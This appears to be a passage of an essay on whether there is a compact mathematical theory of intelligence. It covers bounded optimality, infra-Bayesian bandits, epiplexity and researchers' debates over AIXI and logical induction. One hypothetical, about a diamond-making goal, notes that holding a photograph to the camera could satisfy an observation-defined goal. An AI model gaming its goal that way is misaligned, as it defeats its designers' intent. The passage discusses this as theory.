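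Russell and Subramanian claimed that people can construct provably bounded-optimal programs, and they described a class of agent designs for which the best configuration can be found efficiently. They also suggested that AI could be characterized as the study of bounded optimality, though they allowed that this claim might not hold up over time.

They also defined a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it does at least as well as the best program would on a machine slower by some constant factor. Small differences between machines no longer matter, which leaves more room for general rules.

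One such rule applies when a program needs to know its time limit in advance but nobody knows the deadline. We can run the program with a limit of 1 second, then 2, then 4, doubling each time, and use the last finished answer when the deadline arrives. If the deadline arrives after 60 seconds, the runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds have finished, so we use the answer from the 16-second run. A machine four times as fast always makes up for not knowing the deadline. The rule is short and general, but modest, because someone still has to write the program.

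### Hypotheses that leave things out

In the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy looks for guarantees that a limited learner can have in a complicated world. These are usually *regret bounds*. Regret is how much less reward a learner gets than it could have expected if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. If the regret over T rounds is √T, it is 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round, and the average keeps shrinking as T grows.

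Traps make such bounds impossible, because a single bad guess can leave the agent worse off at every later step. A theory of learning must therefore exclude traps or give the agent help with them. Kosoy has studied agents that can hand a decision to an adviser who knows how to avoid traps. Many of the sharpest results are about *bandits* (named after slot machines), problems in which the agent has the same options in every round and no choice can make later rounds worse.

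The true hypothesis may also be one the learner cannot consider, for instance when the world contains other agents as powerful as itself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) still describes this difficulty, the grain of truth problem, as open, despite the progress with reflective oracles. The usual response is to assume nothing about the world and try to do as well as the best strategy on some list. The paper points out that this is often intractable, and that in bandit problems the guarantee becomes useless when the list is very long.

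*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each option by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set.

Suppose a commuter can cycle to work in 30 minutes or take a bus whose speed depends on thousands of other drivers. She can't model the traffic, but she can consider the hypothesis that the bus takes between 20 and 40 minutes on average, whatever the other drivers do. If this hypothesis is true, the best result she can guarantee is 30 minutes, by cycling, so her regret is measured relative to 30 minutes. Now suppose the bus would take 20 minutes every day, but none of her hypotheses is more precise than this one. She loses 10 minutes a day by cycling, but her regret is still zero.

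The guarantee is therefore only as strong as the best true hypothesis in the learner's set. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true but gives no guarantee. Including it does no harm, because the regret bound applies to every true hypothesis in the set, so the learner still gets the stronger guarantees that come from more precise ones.

In 2024, Kosoy proved that regret of about √T is possible for a large class of bandit problems with hypotheses of this kind. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to a broader setting that includes some problems where actions affect later situations. Neither result dealt with how long the learner's calculations take.

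Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which the calculations are fast. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the chosen option to the average outcome. An adversary chooses any part of the outcome that the equations leave open. The learner keeps a region, small at first, that records which average outcomes look possible for each option. It picks the option whose worst outcome in the region is best, and repeats it for a while. If the average result falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Otherwise the option's average reward is about as high as the learner expected, which is at least roughly what the best option guarantees. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only a few.

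If the learner repeats each option for a fixed number of rounds, its regret after T rounds grows like T^(2/3), or about 10,000 after a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. If it stops as soon as the evidence against its region is strong enough, its regret grows like √T, or about 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to the AI model GPT-6 Astra. No learner can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret of about √T.

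The method works when the options and the outcomes each form a ball of any dimension. If the outcomes instead form a simplex, such as the set of all possible probabilities for win, draw and loss, the problem becomes *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists think have none. The problem is also NP-hard if the options form certain shapes with flat faces. In these cases, finding the best option is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best option is easy but learning is hard.

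*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that infra-Bayesian agents do better than standard learning methods in the worst case. These agents aim to maximise worst-case performance, so this comparison is the one most likely to favour them.

### Information for an observer in a hurry

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it doesn't distinguish a pattern that nobody could find from an obvious one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) proposes a measure for observers with limited computation. It describes data using a model that must run within the limit, plus the extra bits needed to recover the data from the model's predictions. In the shortest such description, the information in the model is the data's *epiplexity*, and the extra bits are its *time-bounded entropy*. The table compares four long records.

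| Data | Shortest program with no time limit | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated | Tiny | Tiny | Almost none |
| Fair coin flips | As long as the data | Tiny | As long as the data |
| Output of a cryptographic random number generator | Tiny | Tiny | As long as the data |
| Games by a chess program that taught itself | Small | Large | Depends on how varied the play is |

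The last row helps explain how a system can learn from data that a short program generated. By the older measure, the games contain almost no information beyond the rules of chess, the training program and some random choices. But an observer who can't rerun the training can learn a lot from them. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn from these only because it doesn't have the simulator's code. If it did, the epiplexity of the simulated data could collapse.

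Epiplexity suits the claim about limited reasoners better than Kolmogorov complexity does, because it counts only descriptions that such reasoners could use. But Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task. It also depends more on the choice of machine than Kolmogorov complexity does, since a program that just meets the time limit on one machine may exceed that limit when run through an interpreter on another. Finding the best model within the limit is again a search through programs, and the definition provides no method for it.

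### Theories and searches

AIXItl and bounded optimality are short specifications of a hard search. Each defines the best program on a finite list, and the list doubles in length with every bit added to the maximum program length. Logical induction is partly a theory, because its criterion describes what good mathematical beliefs are like in the long run, but the algorithm for producing them is another impractical search.

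The context-tree mixture and Kosoy and Pathak's learner are short theories in the full sense, because a computer can follow their rules in a reasonable time and there are proofs that the rules work. Both achieve this by restricting the range of worlds they cover. For the bandits, the hardness results show that this range can't be widened much in several natural directions unless some famously hard problems can be solved efficiently.

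These hardness results concern the worst case. People routinely solve large examples of NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, because the examples they meet are easier than that. A short theory of limited reasoning could therefore still exist for the problems real agents face. It would have to explain what makes those problems easier, and none of these attempts does so for more than a small class of them.

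## The argument from the success of the frameworks

Anyone who still hopes for a short theory of limited reasoning has an encouraging precedent in the search for theories of unlimited reasoning, which has gone rather well. The argument from that precedent runs as follows:

1. The questions of what to believe, how to choose, how to learn and how to predict other agents have each received a short mathematical answer, with strong theorems about it.
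2. That would be unlikely if intelligence had no common structure.
3. Structure found in unlimited reasoners carries over, with modifications, to limited ones.
4. So a compact theory of real intelligent systems probably exists, and people should look for it.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form. It is a reconstruction from the writings of several people, most of whom accept only some of the steps.

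### Who accepts which steps

In his 2012 survey, Hutter called AIXI a "sound and complete" model of a superintelligent agent and credited his field with the first mathematical theory of general AI. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) called Solomonoff induction and AIXI the "closest thing to a definition" of optimal learning in the real world. But they considered it a fundamental flaw that neither theory allows for environments containing equally powerful systems, and they proposed reflective oracles to fix it. All three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers also developed logical induction.

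Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student advised by Hutter, has written a good deal about how far such theories apply. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, he considers the hope that intelligence has a core algorithm that would fit on half a textbook page. He thinks the closest thing so far is arguably a version of AIXI that a program can approximate in the limit.

The inference from success to a common structure is harder to find in print. Demski comes closest to it when he compares agents to living things. Animals resemble one another in many ways, and the theory of evolution explains why. Demski thinks the similarities among agents call for a similar explanation. But his argument starts from those similarities, not from the number of good theorems about ideal agents.

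People support the conclusion for quite different reasons. Altair is "pretty sure" that exact concepts exist for things like agents that accept correction, and that finding them would make the future safer. MIRI gave a more practical reason in a document hosted by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It argued that a theory of probabilistic reasoning for agents that can't deduce everything would make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people understand. That benefit could justify a search even if success is unlikely. In a 2018 discussion, one commenter expected a theory of limited rationality about as neat as electromagnetism, but later withdrew the comment.

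Wyeth accepts most of the successes but doubts the conclusion. In a 2026 exchange, he wrote that maximizing expected utility works quite well as a theory of ideal agents, but that he does not expect a very clean theory of limited agents.

### Four successes or one

The four answers share most of their parts. Solomonoff induction is probability theory with a particular prior, and AIXI adds the rule of maximizing expected value. Agents that use reflective oracles are AIXI with a different set of hypotheses. If probability theory and utility theory were wrong about ideal reasoners, AIXI and the reflective-oracle agents would be wrong too.

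The last two answers reuse earlier parts, so they are weaker evidence than two new discoveries would be. They are still some evidence, because the parts might not have fitted together, and some fitted badly. Solomonoff's bounds on errors did not yield bounds on AIXI's mistakes, and agents could include one another in their hypotheses only after someone thought of an oracle that randomizes.

Unlimited computation also makes short answers easy to give. Whenever people can judge results, they can define the ideal result as the best one in a complete list. For example, the ideal novel of up to a million characters, for a given panel of readers, is the text they would rate highest if they could read every possible text within that limit. This definition takes one sentence, but it isn't a theory of fiction, because it would be just as short if good novels had nothing in common.

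AIXI's search through all possible plans is partly like this. Probability theory is not, because Cox, Van Horn and Joyce derived its rules from weaker requirements without any search. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did much the same for expected utility. Those results would be surprising if ideal belief and choice had no structure. But they are short partly because they don't specify which prior to start from or what to want, and a theory of real intelligent systems would have to explain much of that.

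### Questions without a short answer

The list of four questions also leaves out some that researchers have worked on for years without success. One is about *logical counterfactuals*, claims about what would happen if a settled mathematical fact were different. An agent that knows its own program needs such claims to choose, because it has to consider alternative actions even though the program already determines what it will do.

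Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and decides by looking for proofs about what each choice leads to. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent is going to take the five, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. If the agent finds a proof of that sentence, it takes the five, which makes the sentence true. For some agents that work this way, logicians can show that such a proof exists and that the agent takes the five.

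AIXI avoids the problem because its actions come from outside all its hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* accepts AIXI as a good theoretical model for agents in that position. Embedded agents have further problems that AIXI doesn't, such as subroutines that become powerful optimizers and work against the agent's goals.

A related difficulty arises with *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everything that runs the same decision procedure, so two exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma would both cooperate. Wyeth is fairly convinced that this is the correct theory where it applies, but he doubts that anyone can work out in practice how the choices of two complicated and slightly different networks are connected. He also thinks it does better than ordinary decision theory only in a very narrow range of problems.

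The other unanswered question is how a system can keep its goal while its model of the world changes. Utility theory assumes a fixed list of outcomes, but a learner revises that list. Suppose a designer tells a system to make as many diamonds as possible and defines a diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the system later adopts a physics in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to decide what counts as a diamond in the new theory. Neither Bayes' rule nor the axioms of utility theory can settle this. The designer can instead define the goal in terms of the system's observations, as in some versions of AIXI, but then holding a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera may satisfy the goal as well as making a diamond would.

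### How selective counting changes the odds

A small calculation shows how much these omissions matter. Suppose someone initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to there being a compact theory of real intelligent systems. She thinks each question about ideal reasoning would have a good short answer by now with probability 0.8 if there is such a theory, and 0.4 if there isn't. Each success then doubles the odds in favour of a compact theory (0.8/0.4 = 2), and each failure divides them by three (0.2/0.6 = 1/3).

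| What she counts | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a compact theory |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent successes | 16 | 94% |
| Four independent successes and two failures | 1.78 | 64% |
| Two independent successes and two failures | 0.44 | 31% |
| Four independent successes and two failures, but with 0.7 in place of 0.4 | 0.76 | 43% |

In the third row, AIXI and reflective oracles count as adding nothing to probability and utility theory, which is too harsh. The last row accounts for how easy it is to find short answers when computation is unlimited.

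She may not know about the failures. Suppose people have worked on twelve such questions, and she hears from an enthusiast who always mentions four successes whenever there are at least four. She then learns only that at least four of the twelve questions have short answers. This is almost certain if there is a compact theory, but it is also 77% likely if there isn't. Her probability that there is a compact theory should therefore rise from 50% to only 56%, rather than to 94%.

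The numbers are invented, and a defender could object that the unanswered questions are new. But if a compact theory would still leave half of the questions open today, the 0.8 becomes 0.5. Each success, like each failure, then changes the probability of such a theory only slightly, and four successes with two failures give 63%, almost the same as before.

The success rate also depends on which questions are counted, and there is no neutral list. It would fall if the list included how to invent a useful concept or how to choose which problem to think about, which logical induction leaves open, and it would rise if belief were split into several questions. The record gives some support to the idea that ideal reasoning has a common structure, but it doesn't justify anything close to 94% confidence in a theory of real systems.

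### Does perfect rationality make sense?

In 2018, when Ngo described the view he doubted, he refused to count AIXI as a simple and powerful framework for intelligence. He called it a brute-force approach, and said that counting it would be like treating physics as a simple and powerful description of biology. The laws of physics apply to every cell in a kidney, but a student who knew only those laws would not know what a kidney does.

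Demski wrote a critical review of Ngo's essay, and Ngo replied by distinguishing how a thing functions from what its nature is. For example, people worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that a current is a flow of electrons. Ngo had thought that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions, but he now took it to be studying the nature of intelligence, mostly by asking what happens as intelligence increases without limit. He doubted that this would work.

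Such limits have helped in physics, where Einstein learned a lot by imagining very high speeds. Ngo asked whether the same method would have led anyone to the theory of evolution. A biologist could try to understand fitness by imagining an organism that lives forever and has infinitely many children, but it is unclear whether she would learn anything from this, or whether "perfect fitness" even means anything. A camel is fitter than a polar bear in a desert but less fit on sea ice, and no animal is the fittest in both places. Ngo suggested that intelligence may be similar, so that one system can be more intelligent than another although perfect rationality doesn't exist. He allowed that Thomas Malthus may be a counterexample, since Malthus's work on long-term population growth helped lead to the theory of evolution.

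Demski partly agreed, and said his own recent work had moved away from the limit. But he objected to Ngo's treatment of logical induction as a study of perfect rationality, because uncertainty about mathematics is a problem only for agents with limited computation, and the theory is about how their beliefs improve. He said that researchers on agent foundations inherited the ideal of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and are trying to "drag it down to Earth" by breaking it down until it fits into the physical world. He admitted that, because they start with the ideal, reflective oracles still involve infinite computing power and logical induction needs a massive amount.

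Ngo answered that this won't get far if the starting point is incoherent. He thought that if AIXI isn't useful to study, AIXItl probably isn't either, though he said he knew almost nothing about AIXItl. Demski agreed that AIXItl was the wrong way to make the ideal more realistic, because it forces something uncomputable into a computable form. He thought logical induction had solved new and interesting problems in the course of becoming computable. He also defended the starting point on the grounds that expected values help people with ordinary gambles and statisticians use probability theory every day.

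Logical induction is the best support for the claim that a theory of unlimited reasoners can be extended to limited ones. It applies part of the Dutch book standard to a reasoner that is a computer program, in a weaker form that still has strong consequences. No one has yet extended this result to a program fast enough to use.

A more general difficulty is that limits on computation largely determine how a good reasoner is built. A large enough lookup table can nearly match AIXI's score, and the choice between searching, remembering and estimating matters only when time and memory are short. A theory that assumes unlimited computation can therefore correctly describe what the best systems do without explaining how they work internally.

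A commenter on a post by Wyeth argued that any correct theory of agents with limited computation should become a theory of unlimited agents when the limit is removed, much as relativity becomes Newtonian mechanics at low speeds. Wyeth replied that this shows only what a clean theory of limited agents would be like if one existed. The argument from success depends on the opposite inference, from a clean theory of unlimited agents to a clean theory of limited ones.

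### Three tests for a theory of ideals

Wyeth proposes three criteria for whether an ideal theory is likely to be useful. The definition should be robust, so that arbitrary choices in it hardly matter, just as the details of a Turing machine hardly affect what it can compute. Experience should be able to fill in whatever the definition leaves open. The theory should also have a continuous version that a system can approach through many small adjustments, because nearly all modern machine learning works that way. The table gives his verdicts from *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*.

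| Theory | Robust definition | Experience fills the gaps | Continuous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | Yes | Yes | Yes, in networks trained to predict text |
| AIXI | Not if the universal machine is bad enough | In restricted classes of environments | Partly, in methods that learn to guide a search |
| Logical induction | Not assessed | Yes, with extra guarantees | Hard to see how |
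| Functional decision theory | Unclear, since its formal versions differ | Doubtful | None known |

The first row is generous, because the password machine showed that a bad choice of universal machine can spoil predictions for any length of time that matters in practice. Still, the theories do worse as they take on more of the problems that real agents have, such as acting, reasoning about mathematics and dealing with copies of themselves, and this is a problem for the argument from success.

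Wyeth also says that *Markov decision processes* have probably been far more useful than AIXI, though they are much narrower and, in his opinion, much less elegant. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's action. This assumption holds exactly in many video games, and it allowed people to invent many practical algorithms.

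His 2026 post *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* makes a more modest case for the ideal. He argues that all theories simplify, and that the test is whether a particular simplification helps people think about the problem. He thinks AIXI's division into a learned predictor and a reward signal resembles how developers build current systems, although training on rewards produces a policy with no explicit planning to inspect. In the discussion below the post, he conceded that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best. He hopes to transfer only guarantees that hold regardless of constant factors, and he thinks such factors would probably be enough to ruin an attempt to give a system human values.

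Another participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay had a different doubt about how useful a theory would be. He argued that engineers can build search engines on top of logic gates because the theory of logic gates is precise, so errors don't accumulate from one layer to the next. With an imprecise theory, people can reason about little beyond the things directly related to it. He expected theories of rationality to be imprecise, and AI systems to be several layers away from them. One reply was that a theory can include its own margins of error. For example, computers work even though individual transistors fail, because the designers allowed for those failures.

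### Research without experiments

If theorems about ideal agents carry over to real ones, researchers might learn a lot about real agents without examining any. Altair defended this approach in 2025. He describes agent foundations as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, because it uses mathematical methods to study something in the world. He reads mathematics books, tries to formulate and prove theorems, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. The agents he wants to understand are much more powerful than any that exist, and he thinks building one to study would be too dangerous.

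Altair's model is the theory of computation. Alan Turing had plenty of experience with people who calculated, but Altair doubts that Turing did any experiments for his 1936 paper. People also designed programming languages that could express any computation before they had machines to run them. Altair accepts that such a theory requires some experience, since Archimedes, who had never met anything like a computing machine, could not have invented it. But Altair claims that people now have enough experience of agents and still lack understanding.

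A commenter on Altair's post objects that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may be unusual among intuitive ideas in having such a neat formal theory, so it is a poor guide to whether agency will have one. The commenter also points out that humans and current AI models are available for study. If a theory of agents explains nothing about either, he sees no reason to trust it about the first very powerful systems. He thinks the field should be able to tell which parts of a person's thinking fit the description of an agent, and that this takes data.

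Another commenter replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that counting failures ignores how valuable the successes were. Information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments all came from people thinking about principles. The critic answered that such ideas became reliable only after scientists had tested and corrected them and thrown some out.

The point about value is a good one, but it supports only part of the argument's conclusion, which is that a compact theory is both probable and worth seeking. If one attempt in fifty produces something as important as the theory of computation, people should probably keep trying, but that doesn't make the next attempt likely to succeed.

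### A missing theory or a flawed one

In February 2026, Wyeth published a post on a common phrase in agent foundations, "We are confused about agency", which people usually offer as a reason to delay advanced AI until the mathematics is better. Wyeth thought the phrase overstated the problem, and was about 65% confident that it was simply wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and computer science already share many concepts for describing agents. He compared agency to life, which has a few general principles, such as natural selection, and many different mechanisms. He would rather name particular confusions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

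Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped develop logical induction, replied that a large literature is weak evidence of understanding, because biology had one before Darwin. Wyeth suspected that the study of agency is now more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, though he admitted he didn't know the history well enough to be sure. Benson-Tilsen thought that even a biologist in 1900, who had Darwin's theory, was missing fundamental ideas about how genes control one another, yet might not have felt confused.

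Ngo also replied, this time on the side of those who expect a better theory. He said the phrase means that the existing theory of agency, expected utility maximization, has anomalies and limitations which suggest that a much better one remains to be found, not that agency has no theory. Physicists before Einstein were still confused about space and time, even though they had equations for both that made accurate predictions. Wyeth answered that flaws in the theory of ideal agents don't imply a single better theory, because different models may suit different aspects of limited agents. Ngo accepted that his view of how science progresses relied on there being a clean new theory to find.

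Ngo's reasoning is nearly the reverse of the argument from success, because he expects a better theory on the grounds that the current one fails in specific ways. Nobody can consistently use both arguments at full strength. If short answers to questions about agents make a compact theory more likely, their absence must make it less likely, unless something about the failures points to a simple replacement.

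Anomalies have led to both simple and complicated theories. A small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory could not explain, became evidence for general relativity, whose central equation fits on one line. Exceptions to Mendel's simple ratios of inheritance led to the discovery of linked genes, genes that mask one another and networks of genes that switch each other on and off, and the resulting theory fills thick textbooks. An agent that leaves ten dollars on the table because of a proof about itself is also an anomaly, but nobody yet knows whether it will lead to a simple theory or a complicated one.

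## Whether intelligence is the kind of thing that has a simple theory

We can't tell from the record of theories about ideal agents whether real intelligence is more like gravity or more like heredity. Several other arguments start instead from what people can do, the place of reasoning among the sciences, or what biologists have managed to say about living things.

### From the savannah to the Moon

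Human brains evolved among people who had to find food, avoid predators and get along with one another. None of them had more children because they could calculate an orbit. Yet their descendants, with much the same brains, landed on the Moon. Vanessa Kosoy thinks this is evidence about what intelligence is. In a discussion of her research agenda, she contrasted two views:

- *View A*: a simple mathematical algorithm corresponds to what people call intelligence, and it can solve any problem in some very broad domain.
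- *View B*: intelligence is a large number of unrelated algorithms, each suited to particular problems, and nothing produces them except fairly crude trial and error.

If View B is right, trial and error on prehistoric problems should produce something that solves those problems and almost nothing else. It would be about as likely to solve the problems of spaceflight as an algorithm picked at random. If View A is right, trial and error has a reasonable chance of finding the simple algorithm, because a random search finds short programs more easily than long ones. That algorithm would also work on later problems. So the Moon landings should surprise people who hold View B but not people who hold View A. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work.

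View B is extreme, but some people take similar views seriously. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen allows that the brain may rely on many fundamentally distinct mechanisms that evolved for different reasons. Some evolutionary psychologists describe the mind as a collection of specialized mechanisms, each very good at one thing, such as judging spatial relations or avoiding contagion, and useless for everything else. They argue that these mechanisms together can handle much more than any one of them could alone. This partly explains the Moon landings, since an engineer can use her spatial ability to work on a fuel tank and her social ability to deal with a committee. But mechanisms that work together on problems none of them evolved for are no longer unrelated in Kosoy's sense, and something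 has to select which of them to use.

A commenter on Kosoy's agenda proposed an intermediate view, in which intelligence is a large collection of innovations that each help a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. Suppose someone considers the three views equally likely before taking the Moon landings into account. She then estimates how likely a mind shaped by prehistoric problems would be to reach the Moon under each view.

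| View | Prior | Probability of reaching the Moon | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one simple algorithm | 33.3% | 0.1 | 49.8% |
| B: many unrelated algorithms | 33.3% | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| Intermediate: many broadly useful innovations | 33.3% | 0.1 | 49.8% |

The evidence nearly eliminates View B and leaves the other two tied. The tie depends on the numbers, which are invented. If she gave a collection of innovations only a 0.02 probability of reaching the Moon, her probability for View A would rise to 83%. But Kosoy's argument gives her no reason to do so, because it compares View A only with View B.

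The commenter supported the intermediate view by comparing intelligence with the human body. People can thread needles, climb trees and throw spears. The body does this with many features that each help with a lot of tasks, rather than with a simple core or a separate device for each task. Kosoy replied that the body plan does have a simple core, which is roughly a spine, two arms and two legs with a joint in the middle of each, and fingers. She thought a body with only these features could crudely do nearly everything people do with theirs, and that the rest makes it more efficient and handles the peculiarities of muscle and other tissue.

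She accepted that the intermediate view was plausible, but expected only a few of the innovations to matter under a coarse enough measure of performance. One very coarse measure ignores differences between algorithms whose running times are all polynomial, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs a million of them, and one that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, the first finishes in a thousandth of a second and the second in about 30 trillion years. A theory that treated them as equals could be simple and true, but it would leave out most of what makes the first one useful.

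The Moon landings are also an odd test of an individual mind. People had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone flew, and the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people who had learned most of what they knew from others. So the brain's most important unplanned ability may have been learning from other people and adding to what they knew. One powerful learning algorithm could explain that ability, but so could a few broadly useful skills, such as imitation, language and remembering who is reliable.

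A related argument is that simple rules of reasoning carry over to questions where nobody can check the answer. For example, astronomers make predictions about galaxies that nobody will ever visit, using habits of thought that people developed on problems where they could see their mistakes. Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, included this intuition in a list of those behind different approaches to AI safety. She also listed the opposite intuition, that the details of good reasoning may be as messy as biology, and found both at least somewhat compelling.

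### Algorithms that get longer as they get better

Even if good reasoning has a simple core, the best ways of reasoning might not be simple. A commenter on Richard Ngo's 2018 essay once expected a simple framework for intelligence but came to doubt it. The commenter argued that many problems share some regularities that a solver can exploit, such as those that make Bayes' rule useful, but that others are specific to one problem. Solving a problem in a reasonable time may require exploiting several regularities, so human intelligence could be a "laundry list" of algorithms for the ones people happen to meet.

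The commenter concluded from the example of matrix multiplication that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, is short and takes about n³ steps. More complicated methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4. Ignoring constant factors, going from n³ to n^2.8 cuts the number of steps by a factor of about six when the tables have 10,000 rows.

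Kosoy replied that people should be able to understand the situation either way. There may be a best possible exponent and a comprehensible algorithm that reaches it or comes as close as we like. Or the algorithms may get longer without limit as they approach the best exponent, and finding the next one may become intractable, in which case she would expect a comprehensible proof of this. In either case, she thinks a theory of intelligence should define intelligence and predict how it depends on a program's length and running time.

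In the second case, both sides could claim to have been right, because the theory of intelligent programs would be short but the best such programs would be long. Legg's theorem about predictors already has this form, since it gives a short proof that powerful predictors must be long.

Kosoy added that in the second case human-level AI would probably take much longer, because people could not easily match the enormous resources that went into evolution's search. AI has improved very fast since she wrote this in 2018, which is some evidence against the second case. It is weaker evidence if training finds long algorithms with far fewer resources than evolution used, which is quite possible.

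Improvements also don't always add length. Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of the function that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. For years, researchers used the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Many later switched to a simpler function, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and which made networks with many layers easier to train. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work reliably. The change of function shows that a simple idea can be hard to find. But one function is a small part of a working system, and nobody knows how many such ideas the textbook would need.

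### Whether reasoning is more basic than physics

Kosoy's other argument is about when we should expect a subject to have a simple theory. Nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those that have ever formed on any planet. But we do expect a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents, and an even simpler theory of matter in general. A theory of a narrower subject is longer because it must include extra information to specify which part of the world it describes.

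Kosoy considers the theory of rationality even simpler than fundamental physics, because rationality includes the rules people use to work out which physical theory is correct. Occam's razor should therefore favour a simple theory of rationality as strongly as it favours a simple theory of physics. The theory would describe the whole range of possible minds. She expects particular minds to be complicated, since each has its own flaws and is adapted to its own hardware, goals and surroundings.

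She also thinks such a theory can include limits on computation. Requiring a reasoner to finish in polynomial time means the same thing on nearly all ordinary models of a computer, so it adds little complexity. More exact time limits depend on the machine, so a theory that included them would be messier.

Ngo found this hard to answer directly but was not convinced. He pointed out that people can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, although mathematics is far more complex than the game. Reasoning could likewise be more complex than physics, even though people need it to discover physics. He also thought that most human reasoning, unlike mathematics, consists of drawing loose links between vague concepts, which nobody knows how to formalize.

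Kosoy replied that people's inability to describe their own reasoning proves little, since a learning algorithm can have a complete mathematical theory even if its memory contains no description of that theory. Ngo agreed, but still counted the failure to formalize ordinary reasoning as some evidence against a formal theory. Rohin Shah sided with Ngo. He accepted that rationality is fundamental in some sense, but denied that anything fundamental must have a simple core. Another commenter thought the word "fundamental" was causing the trouble, because rationality is fundamental to how people find things out, while physics is fundamental to what things are made of. On this view, neither needs to be simpler than the other.

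Shah's objection seems right, because Occam's razor is only a way to compare theories with one another. Suppose one theory of good reasoning takes 1,000 bits to state and another takes a million. A simplicity prior strongly favors the short one at first. But if the long theory saves 0.2 bits on each of ten million observations, it saves two million bits in total, about twice its extra length, and becomes the better theory. The razor is a reason to try the short theory first, but it can't guarantee that a short theory fits.

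The argument is stronger as support for the claim about ideals. A standard that applies to every subject can't include details of any particular subject, which is one reason to expect it to be short. But a method can work well by exploiting details of the problems it is usually applied to, and a reasoner with little time may depend on such methods for most of what it does. Kosoy's coarse measure of running time keeps these details out of the theory, which again raises the question of how much we could learn from a coarse theory.

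### Momentum and fitness

Ngo's original essay contrasted two scientific concepts, momentum and fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity. A car that weighs 1,000 kilograms and moves at 20 metres per second has a momentum of 20,000 kilogram-metres per second, whatever its colour or destination. Fitness, in biology, is roughly how well an organism reproduces. It depends on the organism's surroundings, so a polar bear would do badly in a camel's desert, and no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought that people who expected a theory of ideal reasoning were treating intelligence like momentum, when it was more like fitness.

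Kosoy objected that fitness can be well defined as the expected number of an organism's descendants. Scientists also build successful mathematical models around imprecise concepts, such as "atom" and "demand". Even the total momentum of a system has no exact definition in general relativity, except under special conditions. Ngo answered that he had wanted a model of how fitness works, not just a way to measure it. The same complaint could be made about the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, since it doesn't show how to build an agent that scores well.

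Abram Demski accepted much of the comparison. He thought intelligence was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this mattered less than Ngo supposed. Biologists found the theory of evolution without ever finding an equation for the fitness of a camel, and Demski wants that kind of theory for agents.

Parts of the theory of evolution are exact. In its simplest form, the *Price equation* gives the change in the average value of an inherited trait from one generation to the next as the covariance of the trait with fitness, divided by the average fitness. Suppose half the finches on an island have beaks 10 millimetres long and leave one offspring each, while the other half have beaks 12 millimetres long and leave three. The covariance is 1 and the average fitness is 2, so if offspring inherit their parents' beaks exactly, the average beak length grows from 11 to 11.5 millimetres. The equation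 doesn't explain why longer beaks help. Biologists have to study the finches to learn that, or to measure how many offspring they leave.

Ngo doubted that a theory of intelligence comparable to the theory of evolution would be much use. The theory of evolution implies that sexual reproduction helps a species adapt to new surroundings, but it doesn't help anyone build a better bird. He expected a theory of intelligence to offer conclusions such as "agents with more computing power do better in new environments", which would do little to make AI safe. Kosoy answered that people build AI systems themselves, so designing a car is a better comparison than improving an existing bird. Engineers rely on mechanics and thermodynamics to design cars, especially to keep them from exploding.

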